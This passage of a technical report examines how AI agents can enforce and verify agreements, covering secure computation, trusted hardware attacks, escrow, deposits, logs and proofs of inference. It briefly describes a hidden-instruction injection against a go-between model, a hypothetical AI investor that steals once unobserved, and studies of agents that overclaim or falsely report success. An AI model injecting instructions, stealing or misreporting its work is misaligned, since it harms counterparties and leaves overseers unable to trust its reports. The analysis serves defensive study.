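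One remedy is to derive the formal description from the program, so nobody has to keep the two consistent. *AutoTam* (2026) introduces a language for writing executable protocols and a tool that extracts a Tamarin model from the same code. It includes a proof that the translation is sound, and case studies of a signed key exchange and WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. A separate analysis ruled out most types of memory error in both. But Tamarin's symbolic model treats the cryptography as perfect, so this approach would not prove that the laboratory learns only a total. It also would not cover what the code reveals through its running time, or show the clinic that the laboratory is running the program they agreed on.

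## Enforcing the agreement: cryptography, secure hardware and deposits

A correct program protects the clinic only if the laboratory runs it. The laboratory might run an altered version, or stop as soon as it has what it wants. Cryptography and secure hardware can make some kinds of cheating impossible, and escrow and deposits can make cheating unprofitable, but each method still requires the parties to trust something.

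| Method | What it can enforce | What the parties must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | Secret inputs and a correct result | Mathematical assumptions | Slow for large programs |
| Trusted execution environment | The same, for almost any program | The chip's maker and whoever can reach the machine | Physical attacks |
| Shared language model | Secret inputs, for tasks that need judgment | The model and whoever runs it | Mistakes and manipulation |
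| Escrow | Payment on delivery | Whoever holds the money | The holder can keep it |
| Deposit | Promises whose breach someone can prove | Whoever judges the breach | Breaches that nobody notices |

### The cost of computing on hidden data

The simple count of shared patients requires little computation or data transfer. With 8,000 patients and 300 participants, each side has to raise 8,300 numbers to a power. A laptop can do at least 10,000 of these operations a second in a modern group, so each side needs less than a second. The messages contain 8,600 values of 32 bytes each, or about 275 kilobytes.

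Enforcing the clinic's full terms takes more work, because the exact total has to stay hidden until the software has rounded or withheld it. One way to keep it hidden is a garbled circuit. One side writes the calculation as a network of simple logic gates and encrypts it, and the other side works through it without learning any intermediate value. A common version sends 32 bytes for each AND gate. Comparing two 32-bit numbers takes 32 of these gates, so a comparison that a processor normally does in one instruction requires about a kilobyte of traffic. A circuit that merged the two sorted lists and counted the duplicates would need several million gates, or a few hundred megabytes of traffic, which is manageable once a month.

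Running a language model this way is much less practical. A model with 7 billion parameters does about 7 billion multiplications for each token, or word fragment, it produces. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 500 gates, so a garbled circuit would require sending more than 100 terabytes per token. Specialized systems are far more efficient. In 2023, PUMA, which divides the work among three computers, took about five minutes per token with a model of this size. Later systems are faster, but a negotiation can take thousands of tokens, so for now cryptography is better suited to the small calculation at the end than to the negotiation itself.

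### Secure hardware and physical attacks

A trusted execution environment can run much larger programs. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a 2024 benchmark in which using one slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%. These chips are powerful enough to run language models, so both parties' agents could negotiate inside the hardware.

In return, the parties have to trust the chip's isolation. Schlegel and Sun list ways an attacker can infer secrets from a program's timing, from the parts of memory it uses, or from instructions the processor runs in advance. Careful programming can prevent some of these attacks.

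Physical attacks are harder to prevent. In autumn 2025, researchers published three, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, against secure hardware from Intel or AMD. In each case, someone with access to the server placed a device between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost from about $50 to $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered keys that the hardware uses to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can forge valid-looking attestations for a program running outside secure hardware. The manufacturers say these products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks.

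The clinic therefore needs to know where the machine is and who can open it. A machine in the laboratory's own office would be a poor choice even with a valid attestation. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) suggests guarding against physical access by adding "proof of cloud", evidence tying the machine to a cloud provider's data centre. It also suggests dividing a secret among several providers so that no single one can read it.

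### A language model as the trusted party

Some tasks need judgment that nobody can write as an ordinary program, such as deciding whether two drug companies' secret research plans overlap enough to justify a joint project. In 2025, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed giving both sides' secrets to a capable model, which would act as the trusted go-between. The model would keep no memory of the exchange, and the system would restrict its output, for instance to "yes" or "no".

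This would cost the same as an ordinary request to a model, which is well under a dollar for reading 100 pages at $5 per million tokens. But the counting protocol has a simulator argument to prove that it reveals only what it should, and there is no such proof for the model. One company could hide an instruction in its own plan, telling the model to answer "yes" only if the rival's plan mentions a certain compound. A one-word answer limits this leak to one bit per run, so the companies would also have to limit the number of runs.

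The clinic and the laboratory would also have to trust whoever runs the model, unless it ran in secure hardware. Attestation could then show which model and instructions were in use, but not that the answer was right. They have no reason to accept these risks, because ordinary code counts matches more reliably than a language model.

### Why a fair exchange needs a third party

None of these methods makes the laboratory pay. If the clinic reveals the total first, the laboratory can keep its £2,000, and if the laboratory pays first, the clinic can keep the total. An exchange is fair if both sides get what they were promised or neither does. No protocol can guarantee a fair exchange when the two parties can only send each other messages.

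The reason is that messages arrive one at a time. At the start, neither side can obtain the other's item without further help, and by the end of an honest exchange both can. Each message helps only the side that receives it, so one side must be able to obtain the other's item first. If that side is dishonest, it can then stop sending messages. Adding acknowledgements doesn't solve this, because the same argument applies to the longer protocol.

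The parties can reduce the risk by releasing their secrets a little at a time, so that a party who quits is only slightly ahead. They can also make the crucial moment random, so that a cheat has to guess when to stop. Neither method eliminates the risk. Secure hardware doesn't either, because its owner can disconnect it from the network at the crucial moment.

A third party can solve the problem by collecting both items before releasing either. In a variant called optimistic fair exchange, the two sides swap directly and call on the third party only if something goes wrong.

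A blockchain can also play this role. The clinic could encrypt the total, publish a hash of the key, and give the laboratory a zero-knowledge proof that the key decrypts the correct total. The laboratory would then lock £2,000 in a smart contract that pays the clinic if it publishes the key within 24 hours and otherwise returns the money. Publishing the key by the deadline would both release the payment and let the laboratory read the total.

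Agents can therefore do without a bank or a lawyer, but they still need some third party. The blockchain's operators are one, because the exchange fails if enough of them block the clinic's message until the deadline passes. The parties can still choose how much power to give the third party. An escrow agent could steal the £2,000, whereas the smart contract can only pay it to the clinic or return it to the laboratory.

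### How large a deposit must be

Escrow covers a single exchange, but some promises last longer, such as the laboratory's promise not to pass the total on. A deposit gives the laboratory a reason to keep such a promise. Suppose the laboratory would gain *g* by breaking it, but would forfeit a deposit *D* if someone detected and proved the breach, which has probability *p*. Its expected profit from cheating is *g* − *pD*, so cheating does not pay if *D* is at least *g*/*p*. With a gain of £1,000 and a 20% chance that the breach is detected and proved, the deposit must be at least £5,000.

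This assumes that the laboratory keeps its gain even after someone proves the breach. If it also has to hand back the £1,000, a deposit of £4,000 is enough.

False accusations increase the required deposit. If an honest laboratory has a 1% chance of wrongly losing its deposit, cheating raises the risk by only 19 percentage points, from 1% to 20%. The deposit must then be £1,000 ÷ 0.19, or about £5,260. An honest laboratory would lose about £53 on average, so it would be willing to pay less.

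Deposits protect secrets poorly because leaks are hard to trace. If only one leak in 100 were discovered, deterring someone who stood to gain the same £1,000 would take a deposit of £100,000. A deposit also wouldn't stop someone who wanted to harm a particular patient and did not care about the money. The clinic should protect its list with cryptography or hardware, and use deposits for breaches that are easy to prove, such as a missed deadline.

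### Settlement with deposits and fraud proofs

The Internet-Draft *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) builds deposits into a complete procedure for paying agents for work. It is an individual draft, unrelated to the Basis Research Institute's Pact language, and Sharma knows of nobody exchanging messages under it yet.

A buyer and a seller sign a contract stating the price, the deadline, a test for the finished work and what the seller owes if the work fails. A service called the facilitator holds the buyer's payment, the seller's deposit (the bond) and a separate fund for checking the work. After the seller delivers, an independent verifier runs the agreed test, and the facilitator releases the payment if the work passes. The facilitator keeps the bond for a set period, during which anyone may still submit a fraud proof, which is evidence that the work fails the test. If the seller delivers nothing by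 the deadline, the buyer gets the payment back and the seller can lose its bond.

The required bond depends on the price *P*, the probability *q* of catching and proving a breach in time, and any amount *E* that the seller receives before the check. PACT requires a bond of at least

*P*(1 − *q*)/*q* + *E*.

This is the *g*/*p* rule in another form. A seller who does no work saves its costs, which should be no more than the price, so *P* replaces *g*. For a £1,000 job with a 20% chance of detection, the seller must have £5,000 at stake. If the buyer pays nothing in advance, a cheating seller risks losing the £1,000 payment, so the bond is £4,000. If the buyer pays everything in advance, the bond must be £5,000.

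Sharma gives the example of a job priced at 180 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, with a bond of 18 USDC. The draft calls a 10% bond conventional, but it deters cheating only if the chance of detection is at least 180/198, or about 91%. If the chance were 50%, the bond would have to equal the price. The example avoids this problem by testing every delivery before any payment. PACT then treats detection as certain and needs no bond for deterrence, although a real verifier could make a mistake or take a bribe.

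Sharma estimates that checking every delivery is practical only when a check costs a small fraction of 1% of the price. At around 1%, checking a random sample is efficient, but the bond needed to keep fraud rare approaches the price. Above roughly 10%, no bond a seller would reasonably post makes it worthwhile for outsiders to look for fraud.

When someone proves a breach, the buyer first gets back any payment still in escrow. The checking fund repays the challenger's costs, and the bond compensates the buyer before it pays the challenger a reward. In the first version of the draft, a cheated buyer recovered nothing from the bond.

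A seller can bribe a challenger not to claim the reward. If the challenger would earn £500 by reporting a fraud that would cost the seller £5,000, a £1,000 bribe leaves both better off. PACT pays the full reward to everyone who independently finds the same fraud, so the seller may have to bribe several people. It also lets the buyer submit a fraud proof. Sharma acknowledges that a determined seller can still bribe the challenger if only one person finds the fraud.

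Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for the clinic, because outsiders cannot check a count for errors without seeing the lists. PACT does not let a contract rely on outside challengers who cannot see its content. The clinic and the laboratory would need a verifier they both trusted with the lists, or a way to show that a total is correct without revealing them. They would also have to trust the facilitator with the money, because PACT requires signed records that would expose a theft but does not prevent one.

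### Showing an invention to an agent that forgets

Software can also make commitments that people cannot, such as a commitment to forget information. This could help with a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in 1962: a buyer will not pay for an idea without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. Non-disclosure agreements are only a partial remedy, because misuse is hard to detect and costly to prove in court.

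Stephenson and colleagues propose that an inventor and an investor each send an agent into a trusted execution environment. The inventor's agent explains the idea in full, the investor's agent evaluates it, and they bargain over a price. If they agree, the investor receives the idea and the inventor receives the money. If not, the hardware deletes everything, and the investor learns only that there was no deal. The lack of a deal can still reveal something about the idea. If the investor told its agent to refuse any invention that uses a certain material, a refusal would suggest that this one might use it.

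In their model, the inventor could earn a fraction *a* of the invention's full value by developing it alone. Without protection, she reveals nothing, because the investor could copy whatever she showed. With protection, the two sides split the extra value equally, which gives her (1 + *a*)/2 of the total. If an invention is worth £1 million with the investor's help and £400,000 without it, protection raises the inventor's payoff from £400,000 to £700,000 and the investor's from nothing to £300,000.

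Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure followed by a sale is the only equilibrium if both agents are loyal and competent and the invention is worth no more than the hardware can protect. To estimate that limit, they imagine a secret divided among five cloud providers so that any three could reconstruct it. They assume that three colluding providers would have a 4.4% chance of being caught, and that each would then lose $7.5 billion. Under these assumptions, which they call "somewhat ad hoc", collusion would be unprofitable for any secret worth less than about $1 billion. The estimate covers providers that have a business to lose, but not an employee or intruder who could use one of the cheap physical attacks published later in 2025.

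Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted hardware, but they can only show properties the investor thinks to ask about. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer who expects a forklift sees proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, but the item is an elephant. The proof may also reveal too much, since a rival can benefit just from learning that something is possible.

The agents do not have to be perfect. A spending limit restricts how much the investor's agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer below her share. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that these two safeguards preserve most of the gains, but in their calculations half of the worthwhile deals fail. They assume that the investor's agent is as likely to offer too little as too much, so the inventor's agent rejects half of all offers, however small the errors are. With moderate errors, both sides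 still expect to do better than with no arrangement. The inventor could save many of the failed deals by telling her agent to accept any offer above what she could earn alone.

### Whether models respond to evidence of security

The proposal works only if the inventor's agent discloses details when the hardware is secure and withholds them when it is not. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model represented the seller of ten inventions and answered a buyer's question about them. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored every answer, including its own, from 0 (disclosed nothing) to 1 (disclosed everything). The table gives averages over 2,000 runs.

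| What the seller's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.303 |
| It is in secure hardware | 0.445 |
| It is in secure hardware, and an attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It is in secure hardware, but an attestation check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than after the bare claim, by between 40% and 99%. After a passed check, seven models disclosed more, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rising from 0.237 to 0.640. The other three disclosed less, and GPT-4o's score fell by 71%. The bare claim raised average disclosure by nearly half, although anyone can write such a claim in a prompt.

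The hardware and attestation were simulated, and the check returned only "true" or "false". Low disclosure may therefore reflect sensible caution about this result rather than a failure to understand. But Bottazzi and Park began the study after a similar disappointment in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances. Models whose talks would stay secret unless they reached a pact formed fewer and weaker alliances than models without this protection.

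Ordinary software on an inventor's own computer, instead of a model, could check the attestation and send the invention to the secure machine only if the attestation was valid. The software could then instruct the agent to answer every question. This would stop an easily deceived model from revealing the invention on an insecure machine, but it would not make an overly cautious model answer freely.

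### When forgetting helps

Schlegel and Sun study forgetting more generally, using an imaginary pill that permanently erases chosen memories. In their model, the other players see someone take the pill. Language models come close to this kind of forgetting, because a model retains nothing from a conversation unless other software stores it. Proving that nobody kept a copy is difficult and again takes secure hardware.

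In one of their examples, a shop sells the same item to the same customer on two days. The item is worth the same to the customer on both days, an amount equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100. If the shop remembers a purchase, it will charge more the next day, so the customer hesitates to buy on the first day. In equilibrium, the shop charges £30 on the first day, and only customers who value the item at £60 or more buy it. The next day, the shop charges those customers £60 and everyone else £30. Over the two days, it earns an average of £45 per customer. A shop that provably forgets its customers charges £50 each day and earns an average of £50 per customer over the two days.

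But this reduces the average benefit to customers (what the item is worth to them minus what they pay) from £32.50 to £25. The combined gain of shop and customer also falls slightly, from £77.50 to £75. A principal should therefore check who benefits before accepting an agent that forgets.

Forgetting can also protect a negotiator from pressure. Schlegel and Sun describe a buyer who offers $4,000 for a carpet while the seller holds out for $10,000. Normally, each side waits to see whether the other is truly stubborn, which wastes time. If the buyer's agent forgets how long it has been waiting, the seller cannot wear it down, and so gives in. This works when only the buyer's agent can forget, because if the seller's agent could too, both might hold out.

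Forgetting can benefit both parties, as another example shows. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes an AI system that invests a client's money after a free trial. If the system cannot remember whether the trial is over, it behaves honestly throughout, because the client could catch it trying to steal during the trial, when there is no money to take. A system with a perfect memory would behave well during the trial and steal afterwards. The client would expect this and refuse to deal with it, leaving both worse off.

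### Agents that read or simulate each other

Two programs might also trust each other because each can read the other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program could cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. This is safe but fragile, because one extra space in the other program's code would prevent cooperation.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. One of them defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about a program that is itself looking for a proof about the first. When the researchers asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the two copies would do, around 95% guessed that both would defect.

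The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system of logic can prove the statement "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be "both programs cooperate". Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so a proof of S would make S true. The programs can prove this by reading each other's code, so by the theorem a proof of S exists. Programs that search long enough will find it and cooperate.

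The same logic leads two copies of a seemingly friendlier program to defect. This program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, and each copy finds such a proof. The more suspicious program therefore does better against a copy of itself, and it never cooperates with a program that defects.

These results assume that each program can read the code the other will run, that the proof system is sound, and that the proof search is long enough. In 2022, it was still an open problem whether two such programs could finish on an ordinary computer. Language models meet these conditions poorly, because nobody knows how to prove what a model will do in an open-ended negotiation, even with a complete copy of it. The clinic's and the laboratory's agents could instead write short programs to act for them, and use attestation to show which programs were running. For example, a program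 that releases a total once a payment is locked is small enough to analyze.

Simulation needs no proofs. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the players have a fixed chance of watching a simulation of themselves playing the game before they act. The simulated players have the same chance of first watching a deeper simulation, and so on. This works only if players cannot tell whether they are in a simulation.

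Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player £3 and mutual defection £1, while a player who defects alone gets £5. Both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection. If the chance of each further simulation is 80%, a player considering defecting has a 20% chance of being in the real game and getting £5. Otherwise it is in a simulation, and the players who see it defect will also defect, leaving each real player with £1. Defecting is therefore worth £1.80 on average, compared with £3 for cooperating.

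The paper proves that such a game is equivalent to one that the players repeat indefinitely, so cooperation can be stable even between players who will meet only once. Many other outcomes can be stable too, including mutual defection, so the players still have to settle on a good one.

Language models are easy to copy and rerun, so simulation is more practical for them than proof. At 80%, the players would play the game five times on average, including the real one. But simulating the clinic's agent accurately would require its private instructions, including the clinic's lowest price, so the simulations would have to run in secure hardware, where the laboratory could watch the agent's moves without reading its instructions. Even then, the laboratory might work out the clinic's lowest price from how the agent bargained.

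## Verifying and reporting what happened

Once the laboratory has its total, the clinic's manager will want to know whether both sides kept the terms. The clinic's agent might report that "the laboratory learned one total, from a list of 300 names that the sponsor had signed". This sentence combines four kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
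|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The laboratory sent a request on 4 May | The laboratory's signature on the request | It may have sent other requests too |
| Program | The agreed counting program produced the total | Attestation, a repeat run or a zero-knowledge proof | The program may not do what the manager wanted |
| Inputs | The 300 people are in the trial | The sponsor's signature | The sponsor may have signed a false list |
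| Outcome | The laboratory received one permitted answer and nothing else | A complete set of records, checked against the terms | Information may have passed by a route that nobody records |

Strong evidence for one claim cannot make up for missing evidence for another. For example, even a flawless proof that the counting program ran is worth little if the list was false.

### Logs and receipts

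The easiest evidence to produce is a log whose entries each contain a signature and a hash of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. The log's owner could still rewrite and re-sign everything from entry 40 onwards, so the other side should keep a recent hash. If the clinic and the laboratory exchange their latest hashes after every count, neither can secretly rewrite entries made before the last exchange.

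A log can pass all these checks and still be incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log contains three emails, with valid signatures and hashes, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. Zhao proves that nobody can confirm from an agent's own records that all its actions followed a policy, because the records would look the same if the agent had broken the policy once and left that action out. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash-linked log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

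The remedy is a second record that the agent does not write. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call sign a receipt for what it observed, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it. The clinic could then compare the laboratory's receipts with its own agent's log. But a laboratory that had tricked the agent into sending patient records would not want to issue a receipt for them. To catch leaks, the clinic needs its own gateway that every outgoing message must pass through.

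### Public transparency logs

The owner of a private log can show different versions to different people. A public transparency log makes this much harder. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

Such a log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one, the log's operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below. The operator can also prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. If outsiders compare the roots they receive, they can detect an operator who shows the clinic one history and the laboratory another.

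The clinic would publish only hashes of its records. Each record should include a long random value, because a plain hash does not protect short contents such as patient numbers. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes the result as proof of existence and integrity, meaning that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. The record may still have been false when it was written.

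### Showing that a program ran

Attestation gives direct evidence about a program. If the hardware signs the program's hash along with hashes of its input and output, the clinic can link a particular total to a particular run. This adds very little overhead, but the evidence is only as reliable as the hardware.

An auditor can check a result without relying on the hardware by running the same program on the same inputs and comparing the results. This suits a bill or a policy check better than the count itself, which has to keep both lists hidden.

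Language models are harder to check this way. Graphics chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, and one changed token can alter everything after it, so two runs of the same model on the same prompt may produce different text. *TOPLOC* instead compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and in tests it detected every changed model, prompt or level of numerical precision without a false alarm. The checker still needs the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

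If the weights are public, checking a model's output can take far less work than running the model. Most of a model's computation is multiplying large tables of weights by lists of numbers. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a server does the multiplications and the user's computer spot-checks them. Spot checks alone would usually miss a single wrong number among thousands, so the system uses an error-correcting code, which spreads any error across many positions. If an error changed a fifth of the positions, for example, 100 random checks would all miss it with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. With this method, a laptop produced 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model that it could not run on its own, and the server did almost no extra work.

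### The cost of proving a language model's run

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check a model's run without seeing the weights or repeating the work. In 2024, producing these proofs was slow even for small models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a leading system of the time, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with outside collaborators, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) are much faster. Both date from November 2026, but Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge.

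| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Length | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Time to prove on one graphics chip | About 9 seconds per request, in batches | 92.5 seconds |
| Size of proof | 18.8 megabytes | 141 megabytes |
| Time to check on one processor thread or core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

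FlashProve's nine seconds is an average for requests handled together. Proving a single request takes 58.8 seconds, according to Merbaum and colleagues. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve needs about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. The figure for Sable is 41 to 50 times, but it is measured against a different baseline.

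Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, writes that a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the given text. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including any random choices and the point where the reply ends. But Sable would gradually leak a secret model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve accepts no more than 1,024 tokens of context and hides a model's weights but not its architecture.

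Both systems prove replies from a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, so a company would have to serve that version to its customers. In a test on ordinary text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 had the same first choice of token as the original 86.3% of the time. With two newer Qwen models, the change lowered scores by at most 1.7 percentage points on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove replies from models served in the normal way, but it is a preprint by one independent researcher, and part of its zero-knowledge argument is unfinished.

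Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At the same hourly rate, a 16,384-token proof would cost about 28 cents, far less than a £2,000 fee. The clinic would still gain little from proof of which model the laboratory's negotiating agent used, because that does not affect the offer it receives. A proof would be more useful if the parties had appointed a model as arbiter, like the one that rates hotels in Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract. Either side could then check that the agreed model produced the rating, but not that the rating was fair.

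### Auditing a sample

Checking randomly chosen parts of a run takes less computation than proving the whole run. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company running the model first commits to every intermediate value with a Merkle root, then reveals the values that the checker picks. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. The company must commit before it learns which values will be checked, or it could falsify only the others.

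The same approach works for a whole interaction. Suppose an execution trace has 500 steps, five of them false, and an auditor checks 50 at random. The chance that the sample misses all five is

(450/500) × (449/499) × (448/498) × (447/497) × (446/496) ≈ 0.59,

so the auditor finds at least one with probability of about 41%. Raising this to 95% would take 225 checks. If only one step were false, 50 checks would find it just 10% of the time. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to look for widespread carelessness, but the auditor should check every step that could do serious harm by itself, such as each release of a total.

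A deposit can make up for a small sample. If the chance of detection is 41%, a deposit of about £2,430 will deter a laboratory that would gain £1,000 by cheating. If the chance is 10%, the deposit must be £10,000. If each check costs £2, the auditor can check 50 steps for £100 and rely on the deposit, or check all 500 for £1,000 and need no deposit to deter this kind of cheating. If proofs cost 20p a step, the laboratory could prove all 500 steps for £100, the same as the cost of checking the sample. The clinic should still insist on full proofs wherever a false step could expose a patient list, because deposits protect secrets poorly.

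### Models that prove their answers

A proof that a model ran does not show that its answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train models to prove that their answers are correct. Someone checking such a proof does not need to know which model produced the answer or who ran it.

A model can prove that its answer is correct through an interactive proof, an exchange between a prover (the model) and a verifier. The prover may be dishonest and have unlimited computing power. The verifier is a fast program written by people. It receives the question and the model's answer, may query the model over several rounds, and then accepts or rejects. An honest prover with a correct answer can always convince the verifier. If the answer is wrong, the verifier accepts it with a small probability of at most *s*, whatever the prover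 does. A model that convinces the verifier on a share *β* of questions must therefore answer at least a share *β* − *s* of all the questions correctly.

The experiment used greatest common divisors. For example, if a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, it can prove this with two more numbers, −1 and 3, because 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. No proof of a wrong answer can pass, so *s* is zero, and the verifier doesn't need to send the model any queries.

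Amit and colleagues trained a small model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In Transcript Learning, the model imitates examples of proofs that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model needs no examples because it writes its own proofs and learns from those that pass, but it must already be able to write a passing proof sometimes. A third version adds the calculation's intermediate steps to the examples. The table gives results on 1,000 new pairs.

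| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The models learned to give correct answers more easily than to prove them. After plain Transcript Learning, nearly all the answers that the verifier rejected were correct. When the training examples included intermediate steps, a user would get a guaranteed answer 96% of the time and would know when to look elsewhere. The models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the examples showed, so they were not simply copying out the calculation.

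Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers has since become a common way to train large language models, and Amit and colleagues describe it as an implementation of their method. But developers mostly use the checker during training, and users of the finished model usually get an answer without a proof. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well as the prover. This could help when nobody can write a checker for a task, but a learned verifier is not guaranteed to reject wrong answers from every possible prover.

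Amit and colleagues' method needs a separately trained model for each task, and each task must have a checkable answer. An agent could prove that a proposed deal satisfies every numerical limit in the clinic's policy, but not that a three-day delay was reasonable.

### Evidence about the physical world

Some terms concern things that no program can observe. Suppose the laboratory sends the clinic a drug that must stay below 8°C in transit. An authenticated sensor uses a secret key to sign each temperature reading along with the time, so nobody can change the readings afterwards. But a driver could put the sensor in a refrigerator and leave the drug in a hot van.

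The clinic also needs to know that the sensor is genuine. A physical unclonable function uses tiny, random differences between chips that even the manufacturer cannot reproduce. Each chip responds differently to the same electrical input, called a challenge. The manufacturer records many challenges and responses before selling the chip. The clinic later sends an unused challenge and checks whether the response is close enough to the recorded one. For some designs, an attacker who has seen enough responses can train software to predict the others. Even a sound design identifies only the chip, so the package needs a seal that destroys the chip if someone removes it.

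Proving deletion is harder still, but a simple device can prove that it has erased its memory. The clinic sends enough random data to fill the memory, then asks for a hash of that data combined with a new random number. The device can answer correctly only if it kept all the random data, which leaves no room for the old data. The clinic must know exactly how much memory the device has, and the test doesn't show whether other devices hold copies.

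No digital proof can establish that nobody kept a copy, because copying ordinary data leaves no mark on the original. Cryptographers have designed schemes for certified deletion that rely on the fact that quantum states cannot be copied perfectly, but these schemes don't apply to the clinic's records, which are ordinary data. The secure count is safer because it avoids handing over the data at all. Similarly, a signature on the trial list shows that the sponsor vouched for 300 people, but only an inspection could show that they exist.

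ARIA has funded short exploratory projects on physical trust between robots and on cryptographically verifiable supply-chain data. They ended in February 2026.

### Who should write the report

Two studies suggest that it is unwise for a principal who cannot read a long execution trace to rely on the agent's summary. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent gave a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

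*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of success with the actual state of the software they were using. In a set of tasks with everyday apps, 75.8% of failures by agents that signal when they have finished came with a false signal of success. Other language models, used as judges, were poor at detecting false success. When agents ended with a confident message, the judges treated that confidence as evidence of success. The everyday-app tasks had no such message, but long and complex sequences of actions misled the judges, and the best of them did little better than chance. A second model that only reads the first one's account therefore adds little protection.

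The report should instead come from records that the agent did not write, and ordinary code should make the comparisons wherever it can. Zhao recommends settling four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". One proven violation is enough to contradict a claim that every action followed the policy, but supporting the claim takes evidence that covers every action. A report for the clinic might look like this:

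| Statement about May | Records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory received one total | The log of the gateway that every answer must pass | Supported |
| The list had 300 names and the sponsor's signature | The signature, and a proof from the counting program | Supported |
| The laboratory did not pass the total on | None | Undecidable |

The agent could still turn the table into plain English, provided that the manager also gets the table.

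A separate auditor is most useful when it can see both sides' records and has no stake in the result. It does not need the patient lists, since it can check signatures, hashes and proofs without them. ARIA also counts interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as part of reporting. If interpretability becomes reliable, it might help an auditor find out why an agent disclosed something, which a log of the agent's actions may not explain.

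### Settling a dispute

Auditors can find a discrepancy, but the parties also need an agreed way to resolve it. Suppose both sides run the same billing program and get different results after a million steps. Each side publishes a hash of the program's state at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the error is in the second half; if not, it is in the first. After about 20 rounds of halving, a single step remains, and a referee can run it to see who is right. Solberg notes that settling disputes by re-execution requires at least one honest party and a program that always gives the same result for the same input.

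Many disputes will instead depend on a missing record. Zhao describes a case where a server lost an hour of approvals while staff were moving its files. The auditor could not tell whether anyone had approved an email sent in that hour, so the correct verdict was "undecidable". That verdict does not settle who should pay. Always giving the benefit of the doubt to the party that lost the record would give it a reason to lose embarrassing records, but always ruling against that party could make an honest firm forfeit a large deposit because of a disk failure. The contract could make each party responsible for the records it agreed to keep, with a modest fixed penalty for an isolated loss and the full remedy for repeated losses.

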